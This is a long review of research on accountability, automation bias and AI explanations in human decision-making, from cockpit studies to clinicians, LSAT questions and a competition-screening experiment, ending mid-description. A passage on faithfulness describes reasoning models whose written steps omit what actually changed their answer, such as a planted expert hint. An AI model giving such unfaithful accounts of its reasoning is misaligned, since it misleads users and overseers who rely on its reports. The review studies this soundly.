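Several experiments suggest that having to answer for their accuracy does not make people more accurate. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. People who had to justify how they reached their estimates (process accountability) judged better than people who had to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability) when the cues simply added up.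 Process accountability had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the cues combined in other ways. The researchers argue that it makes people weigh cues more carefully but doesn't improve judgements that depend on remembering similar cases. An endoscopist's fast recognition of polyps may be a judgement of this kind.

Comparing these two forms of accountability can't show whether either is better than none, since process accountability could do better simply because outcome accountability does harm. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, suspect that this explains many of the favourable results. They cite two 1996 experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates that included people who were not accountable for anything. According to their summary, process accountability did not improve overall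 accuracy compared with no accountability. In the first experiment it improved only calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. In the second it improved only discrimination, which is how well people's judgements separate the cases that go one way from those that go the other. Process accountability also led people to use more of both the relevant and the irrelevant information. The clearest effect was that outcome accountability made judgements worse.

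Either form can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling good answers from bad. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at recognising signs that a country is building nuclear weapons but differ in how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. A forecaster who fears blame for a missed weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and one who fears blame for false alarms will miss more programmes. Similarly, a physician who is blamed only for missed cancers has good reason to reject every "harmless" label, but doing so would not make her better at judging polyps.

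People also game measures of results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, which hurt the firm. Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which people spend their effort persuading superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of thinking about the problem. The chapter presents the case for each form of accountability and for mixtures of the two, without concluding which is best. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) likewise reviews the experiments that favour process accountability and then identifies what the argument for it overlooks.

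### Justifying judgements picked at random

Hoffmann's own experiments resemble a workplace audit in which staff know they will have to explain some of their decisions but not which ones. Participants saw pictures of bugs and estimated how toxic each one was, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre. Toxicity depended on the length of the legs, antennae and wings and on the number of spots. Everyone made estimates for 250 training pictures and was told the correct value after each one. For 20 of these, chosen at random, people in the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Clearer explanations gave them a better chance of winning a 50-euro voucher. Participants then judged 15 new bugs, four times each, without feedback and without having to explain their estimates.

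In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features multiplied one another, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up cues. Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to do harm here, for much the same reason that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. In the second, with 110 people, the features added up, and the researchers expected justification to help. Neither effect appeared in the final test, where the typical error was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for the control group in the first experiment, and 6.2 against 5.8 in the second. People who had justified their estimates did slightly worse in both experiments, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Statistical models fitted to the answers also gave no sign that having to justify some of them had changed people's strategies.

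The final test is the most useful part for judging whether justification preserves skill, because participants no longer had to give reasons. Twenty rounds of explaining had not made people measurably better or worse at the task. The experiments don't rule out a modest effect, since the researchers calculated that the test results favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by only about two to one. Participants also got the correct answer after every training picture. Physicians seldom get feedback that good, and it may leave little for justification to add.

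Having to justify an estimate did lower participants' confidence in it. After each estimate, participants predicted the size of their error, and they predicted larger errors when they had just explained their reasoning. Their actual errors on those trials were no larger, and their confidence had recovered by the next picture. If the same happened with AI advice, having to give reasons would make users doubt right and wrong outputs alike.

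Hoffmann and colleagues allow that a stronger version might work. Their participants wrote each justification after making the estimate, had to do so for only 8% of the pictures, and expected a stranger to read it later. An interview with a superior might produce more pressure. But more recent results don't suggest that adding pressure would reliably help. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that neither process nor outcome accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. It also cites a meta-analysis of people who rate others' performance, in which the effect of accountability varied greatly with who demanded the account, the kind of account, and whether the study took place in a laboratory or at work.

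### When the advice comes from a machine

Linda Skitka, who worked on the 1989 experiment with Tetlock, later studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA Ames. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid even though better evidence contradicts it.

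In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are when nobody tries to prevent them. Eighty undergraduates played a simplified flying game. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

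Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed them all six times. They could have checked the instructions by glancing at another part of the same screen. Students thought the aid was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so the problem was not excessive trust.

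Even so, they performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on events where it was right and lost them roughly half as many where it was wrong. The aim of any accountability rule in such a task would be to recover those losses without giving up the gains.

The same researchers tried accountability as a remedy for automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported on studies with two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias. It is unclear from this wording whether the researchers' instructions made people feel accountable or whether some already did.

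Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a more direct test in 2000. According to the summary by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that accountability makes people check a machine. But this kind of responsibility is closer to outcome accountability than to a demand for reasons, and outcome accountability tended to do harm in the experiments on human judgement. The task may explain the difference. In a flight simulation, everyone knows they can be accurate by looking at the gauges, so an extra reason to care may be enough. Estimating something from uncertain cues is harder. A physician judging a polyp, for example, has no gauge that is always right, and caring more about the result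 doesn't tell the physician how to weigh the cues.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier and her colleagues also tested working pilots, who flew simulated flights in a cockpit with computer displays. As in the student experiments, the automation sometimes missed events or was wrong, so pilots who relied on it could make the same mistakes. This time, the researchers' instructions about accountability had no significant effect on performance. But when the researchers looked through the data afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

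The researchers did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, so this result does not show that accountability works once people take it to heart. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or pilots who had checked carefully may have later described themselves as people who take responsibility because they had done so. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the main result, which makes the finding more likely to be a coincidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

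Employers can require people to justify their decisions, but they can't directly make them feel responsible. The randomized part of the study tested something like such a requirement and found no significant benefit. We therefore can't assume that the students' improvement would carry over to professionals, though the result doesn't prove that such rules are useless for them. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter's instruction adds little, and a rule might do more in a job where responsibility is vaguer.

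When the pilots described how they had decided, they were also likely to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Written justifications may therefore be unreliable about what people saw as well as why they decided as they did.

### Telling people about errors instead

Skitka's second study for NASA tested whether a prompt to verify the automation's output, or training, would get people to check it. It also compared people working alone with crews of two. According to Kupfer and colleagues, the crews were just as prone to automation bias as the people working alone. Participants who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than both the control group and those who only received the prompt. Knowing why the automation needs checking seems to have helped more than the prompt alone.

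Kupfer and colleagues compared similar information with a statement of responsibility, in a task closer to present-day office work. Participants used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose which job applicants would advance to the next stage. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how intensively participants verified the recommendations and how suitable their chosen applicants were.

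People who had learned about possible errors checked more, but to the researchers' surprise, people who had learned that they were responsible did not. Across the experiment, participants who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, though this is only a correlation. People who had learned about possible errors also rated their own decisions more highly, but these ratings don't show that their decisions were better.

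One plausible explanation is that telling people they are responsible raises what they stand to lose from a mistake, but gives them little reason to expect one if they believe the system is nearly always right. Telling them that the system makes errors changes that expectation. A statement about responsibility is also a weak form of accountability, because nobody has to explain their decisions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against on-screen reminders than against reviews in which people must explain their decisions.

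Telling people about a system's errors also has limited effect. The students in Skitka's flying game knew that their aid was unreliable, and even overestimated how often it failed, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Seeing errors firsthand may work better than being warned about them. In several process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people saw the system fail during training and relied on it less during the test, though they may also have relied on it less when it was right.

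With generative AI, it may also be less clear who has to answer for a decision. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that a teacher may feel less answerable if she can say that the suggestion came from the model, or if the school's policy doesn't specify who checks it. On this account, clear rules about review and human authority should make her aware of her responsibility before she decides. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits Tetlock's emphasis on timing, but showing that such rules make teachers catch more errors would require an experiment that randomly assigned them.

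Much of the research on AI advice has focused on other remedies for overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts the main approaches into two groups. One encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves. The other tries to help them understand the system and its reliability by showing them explanations of its output or indications of its certainty.

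## Experiments on showing people the machine's explanation

*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preregistered review of experiments that tested machine explanations with human participants, includes 229 papers. The experiments described below measured how accurate people's decisions were with the AI's help, or how often people accepted its errors, usually within one session. None tested what people could still do without the AI afterwards, so they provide evidence about reliance and assisted performance, but only indirect evidence about expertise.

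### What the software can show

Feature-based explanations mark the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as words in a review or regions of an image. One way to make a heat map of an image is to black out a small square, record how much the model's score for its answer changes, and repeat this across the image. The regions where the score changed most get the strongest colour. A physician looking at a heat map of a scan can see which tissue the answer depended on, but she still has to judge whether that tissue should matter.

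An example-based explanation shows similar cases, perhaps five earlier polyps that received the same label. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different output. For example, the software would have labelled the polyp suspicious if it had been two millimetres wider. Language models can write a rationale in ordinary sentences. A system can also display its confidence, either as one number or as a probability for each possible answer. A probability doesn't really explain an answer, but researchers often test it alongside the other methods because it is a simple way to warn users that the answer may be wrong.

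All of these rest on the hope that a wrong output will come with a visibly bad explanation. If the software has outlined an air bubble, the physician knows she can disregard its label. But if it has outlined the polyp and mislabeled it, she gets no warning, and the outline may even reassure her.

### Explanations that increased agreement

Several early experiments seemed to confirm that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people agree more with such a system will raise their accuracy, even if they never think about the explanation.

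Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In their experiments, 1,626 people either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words. For the LSAT questions, they were written arguments for an answer. The researchers compared these explanations with a simpler display of the AI's answer and its confidence.

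People working with the AI did better on every task than either people or the AI alone, but showing explanations did not improve their performance significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

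A pilot experiment with beer reviews suggests one reason why explanations can increase overreliance. Some participants saw only the words that supported the AI's answer highlighted, while others also saw the words that counted against it, in another colour. Overreliance increased less in the second group, presumably because the other colour drew attention to evidence they might have skipped. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading before reaching the complaint. But showing both sides did not make people more accurate overall. An adaptive version, which showed the case for the alternative only when the AI was unsure, did not produce a significant improvement in the main experiments either.

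### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. This offers an alternative to reading Bansal's result as a sign that people are too credulous to use explanations well. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. Someone answering a question about a passage, for example, had to read the passage either way and then read the AI's argument as well. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

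A simplified calculation shows when checking an AI's output is worth the effort. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, and checking always reveals the right answer. Accepting the output without checking is worth *pb* on average, while checking is worth *b* minus the effort, measured in the same units. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the effort is less than (1 − *p*)*b*. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, the limit is 10 cents' worth of effort when the AI is right 80% of the time and 2.5 cents' worth when it is right 95% of the time.

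An explanation changes the user's choice only if working out the answer without it would take more effort than this limit and checking the explanation would take less. The user can check an easy task without an explanation, and she will skip an explanation that is too laborious to check. The calculation also implies that people have less reason to check more accurate AI, unless mistakes become more serious or checking becomes easier.

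Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one that led out. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. When the AI gave an explanation, it was usually a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. If the recommendation was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the error.

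The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. People given only a recommendation accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no detectable difference in the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted. It also had no clear effect in the medium mazes, where they had expected it to help. It reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50), and an unplanned analysis found that it also made people more accurate there.

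The second study made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") and had to match each word to the maze. They accepted more wrong recommendations than people who saw the highlighted path, in both the medium and the hard mazes. They did no better than people who had no explanation, although the written directions contained the same route as the highlighted path.

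A third, exploratory study made the errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue after crossing the wall. The 15 who saw the blue path never accepted a wrong recommendation. This shows how far overreliance can fall when errors are obvious, but the group was very small, and software that can detect its own illegal moves could also avoid them.

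The fourth study varied the benefit by paying each of 114 people a bonus of one cent per correct answer on some hard mazes and 50 cents on others. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the bonus was larger. In the simplified calculation, the higher bonus raises the limit on worthwhile effort from 0.2 cents to 10 cents. But participants in the first study received no bonus, and maze size still affected their choices. They must have cared about something besides money, perhaps getting the answer right or enjoying the puzzle.

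The last study measured what people would give up to have an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which a participant valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. They clearly valued explanations that saved effort, but highlights had not clearly reduced overreliance in medium mazes. The number of credits someone will give up for an explanation therefore isn't a measure of how many errors it will help them catch.

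These results fit the cost-benefit account well, although the first three studies are less independent than they appear because they share participants. The fourth used new participants and again found that highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes. The larger difficulty is that a path through a maze nearly proves the answer, because if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. An outline around a polyp does not prove that the AI is right, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights on ordinary images and sentences give only incomplete information about how a model works.

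Making explanations easy to check may also conflict with preserving skill, because someone who follows a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall gets little practice at solving mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test how well participants could solve mazes alone afterwards. But if practice matters, the explanation that best reduces overreliance could do the least to improve unaided performance.

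### Tasks that take long and tasks that are unclear

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that highlighting the words behind an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but not when they were hard. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw which words had counted most for and against that suggestion.

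Zhang and colleagues measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8. The 0.2 is roughly the share each of the five professions would get if people guessed at random. A biography would score 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 0.5 if 60% did. The test biographies included 14 that the AI had classified wrongly, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66, and each participant saw five of them with the AI's suggestion.

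On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. Acceptance of wrong suggestions rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with highlights, so the highlights may have done some harm on the hardest biographies. The effect of highlights changed with difficulty to a statistically significant degree for agreement with the AI (*p* = .039) but not for accuracy (*p* = .118). When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each level with unaided decisions, they found no significant difference between seeing highlights and not seeing them. This is suggestive evidence that highlights stop helping on hard decisions, and weaker evidence that they make those decisions worse.

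The tasks in the two experiments were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone with enough patience can find the one correct exit. A biography of a surgeon who teaches at a university takes no longer to read than any other, but it is hard to classify because two professions fit. Highlighting "university" and "surgery" doesn't settle which one is correct. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction, and it reconciles most of the apparent conflict between the results. An explanation can help by making a reliable check easier, but only if the user has such a check to begin with.

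Vasconcelos and colleagues found no benefit from highlights in easy mazes. Zhang and colleagues had also expected none on easy biographies, but highlights seemed to help there. One possible reason for the difference is that people can see the way through a small maze almost at once, while even an obvious biography takes some reading. A highlight on an irrelevant word could then expose an error more quickly. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

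Medical cases can be hard in both ways. Searching a long colonoscopy video for a missed polyp takes effort, and a mark on the right frame makes checking much easier. But a physician may be unable to tell from the image alone whether an ambiguous polyp is dangerous, however carefully she examines the outline. She might have to remove the polyp and send it to a laboratory.

Whether an explanation is clear also depends on who is looking at it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which showing participants how much each feature contributed to the machine's output improved their reliance on it in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about. An experienced physician may recognise that the software has highlighted an irrelevant shadow, while a trainee may accept the shadow as a clue. If so, a physician who gradually lost her skill would also become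 worse at using the explanations that are supposed to protect it.

### Written rationales for puzzles and arguments

More recent experiments have tested rationales written by language models, which can be much more fluent than a set of highlighted words. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these rationales with other forms of support in three studies of university students. In the first two, the students solved puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing panel.

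In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written rationale or a heat map. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made students more confident without making them more accurate, though a study of 27 students could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

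Students were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were less sure of their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% of the time at the highest. Confidence therefore gave them some protection against copying the AI, but it could also keep them from accepting a good correction.

In the second study, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone and the others saw an AI answer, either by itself or with a rationale, a heat map or the probability of each option. Every student tried ten difficult puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. The third study gave LSAT questions to 80 students in four groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six out of ten. The researchers measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they chose the correct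 answer when it was wrong.

| Task and support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
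| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, written rationales seem to have made the AI's errors harder to notice, and probabilities seem to have made them easier to notice. But each student saw only four wrong answers, and corrected on average about 0.6 of them with rationales and 1.5 with probabilities. The statistical test compared all four AI groups, not just these two, and narrowly missed significance (*p* = .055). The rationales also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to notice than the other's.

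AI answers clearly helped students in this study. Those working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four AI groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

On the LSAT questions, the group with AI rationales was much more accurate than each of the other groups, and the differences were statistically significant. It was also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Bansal and colleagues had also tested written explanations on LSAT questions but found no such gain over stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that earlier work, and students did worse with them than with rationales from ChatGPT-5. Newer models may write more useful explanations, but one study with 20 students per group is weak evidence of that.

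Rationales may suit the LSAT because the question and the explanation are both verbal arguments, so a reader can compare them line by line and notice an unsupported step. On a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate sentences back into shapes, much as people in the maze experiment had to follow written directions. The model's probabilities were also often spread over several options on the visual puzzles, whereas on the LSAT questions it frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A confidence display can't warn users about those confident errors.

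Another possible explanation is that the rationales helped some students understand the questions. Cohen and colleagues required participants to have sufficient English but did not test it. The study also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we don't know how well the students could have done alone. Finally, Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors. This may be a copying mistake, and it makes the statistical evidence on recovery less reliable than the evidence on accuracy.

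Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of support was best on both tasks. Because the task, the model and the explanations all changed at once, their experiments can't show which of these made the difference. Even the most successful group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

### What the experiments show on average

Results vary so much between studies that it is easy to pick ones that suit an argument, so averages across many studies are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes and found that people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average did not do better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This result covers AI assistance in general and does not isolate the effect of explanations.

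Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's answers in a meta-analysis of 27 papers on explainable AI (XAI). The papers covered classification tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong, and the outcome was accuracy while people had the AI's help. AI answers with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with AI answers alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those who saw only the AI's answer.

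| Comparison with AI answers alone | Effect on accuracy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies at high risk of bias reported larger benefits, with an average effect of 0.28 compared with 0.05 in those at low risk. Once Haag removed the high-risk studies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The differences between forms of explanation could easily be due to chance, so the table gives no good reason to prefer feature highlights to examples. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations over AI answers alone.

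Explanations can change behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. In Bansal's experiments, they made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the net effect on accuracy was small. Haag pooled only accuracy, so we can't tell from the meta-analysis how often this happened. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one. This makes the estimate easier to interpret but excludes some of the studies most relevant to building skill.

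The effect of explanations can also vary between people, which an average doesn't show. Cau and Spano (2025) studied need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high need, the opposite of what one might expect. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested for a similar difference in their hard mazes and found no support for it, so it would be premature to design explanations around personality tests.

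### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what led the system to its output. This differs from being persuasive and from being sound, which means that the reasons given support the conclusion. Suppose the polyp software labels a polyp "harmless" mainly because the image came from a camera whose images in the training data mostly showed harmless polyps. A language model then adds the explanation that the polyp is small and pale and has no visible vessels. All of that may be true, and the physician may be right to leave the polyp in place. But the explanation doesn't mention the camera, so it doesn't warn her that the software may mislabel a dangerous polyp filmed with the same camera.

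An explanation can help people check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. The maze experiments used no real AI, and the researchers generated both the recommendations and the highlighted paths. The paths still helped participants find errors, because they could check the paths against the walls. People also wrote the expert rationales for the LSAT questions, so the rationales could give reasons for an answer but couldn't show how the model had reached it.

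Many methods produce feature highlights after the fact, by changing the input and estimating what mattered. Zhang and colleagues note that critics doubt whether the results reflect how the model really works. Highlights may still seem more trustworthy because software computes them from the model itself. Written rationales raise further doubts. Cohen and colleagues gave Claude the number of shapes in some of their visual puzzles because it had trouble counting them, so a rationale that used those numbers would read as if Claude had counted the shapes itself.

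Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, but those steps are also generated text, and the answer may depend on something they never mention. One way to test this is to ask the same question twice, the second time adding a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B and its written steps argue for B without mentioning the remark, they have left out something that changed the answer. Steps that do mention the remark pass this test but may still omit other influences. Cohen and colleagues measured how well students used ChatGPT-5's rationales, not whether those rationales were faithful.

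How much an explanation needs to be faithful to the model depends on what the user wants from it. A trainee who wants to learn why small, pale polyps are usually harmless needs sound reasons, even if the software didn't use them. A physician deciding when to distrust the software needs to know what its labels depend on, and a good medical argument that the software never used could mislead her. Even a faithful explanation may teach people something wrong if the model relies on a poor cue. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

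## Experiments with working professionals

Most participants in the experiments on machine explanations were students or paid online workers, who had little expertise in the task to lose. Professionals might use explanations better, because they can notice a bad reason, or worse, because they might dismiss good advice that conflicts with their own view or accept an argument because it sounds like a colleague's. Researchers have tested professionals on tasks close to their own work, but they measured accuracy with the AI present, agreement with its advice, or confidence, not how well the professionals performed without the AI.

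### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, in the medical journal JAMA) tested 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray.

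Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | about 76% |
| Standard prediction and heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | about 77% |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | about 62% |
| Biased prediction and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | about 64% |

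Clinical training did not protect these clinicians from bad advice, and the heat maps barely helped. When the prediction was biased, clinicians with heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those without, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A heat map may show that a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but the clinician still has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age.

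Without heat maps, the biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard ones raised it, so the AI would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one case in five came with a biased prediction. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, though the intervals are too wide to say that heat maps raise it that much. Even the higher limit is not reassuring for a hospital that doesn't know how often its software is biased.

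### Physicians and laypeople judging skin

An explanation in a dermatologist's own terms may be easier to check than a heat map, which leaves the user to guess what the software detected. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) looks for recognised characteristics of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names those characteristics and outlines where it found them. The researchers trained it on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated with diagnoses and reasons. Because the diagnosis follows from the listed characteristics, a clinician who sees that one of them is absent has a specific reason to doubt the output.

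In one experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with an AI system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations increased trust and confidence, as many advocates of explainable AI hope, but this doesn't show that clinicians caught more of the system's mistakes. The explanations also always came last, so practice may have contributed to the increase.

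DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar conditions.

Laypeople followed the written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, the explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other kinds of help did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

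Physicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. But adding written explanations to the AI's diagnoses didn't improve the physicians' accuracy further. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7% when it came with an explanation. This difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the explanations did harm, but its size suggests that the experiment was too imprecise to rule harm out.

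The explanations helped physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy, according to DHInsights, but didn't make them more accurate. This could matter a good deal, because a primary care physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. The experiment ended with the diagnosis, so it couldn't test whether physicians would make such referrals.

### Screening ideas for a competition

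The most detailed comparison of experts with non-experts comes from outside medicine, in an experiment with 228 evaluators by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the evaluators as experienced, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the research paper, identifies only 72 of them as experts. These were staff, reviewers and affiliates of MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. Another 113 were business undergraduates, and the remaining 43 belonged to a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

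They screened 48 submissions, chosen at random from the 531 that MIT Solve had received for a competition on access to health care. A submission had to meet five criteria to reach the next round. Three were largely factual: it had to be at least a prototype, address the question and depend on technology. The other two called for judgement: it had to be complete and intelligible, and good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

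The language model GPT-4 had assessed every submission on each criterion. It wrote a rationale of around 200 words and gave a percentage for how likely the submission was to pass. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a fail, because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 therefore recommended passing 20 submissions and rejecting 28, 11 of them on factual criteria and 17 on matters of judgement.

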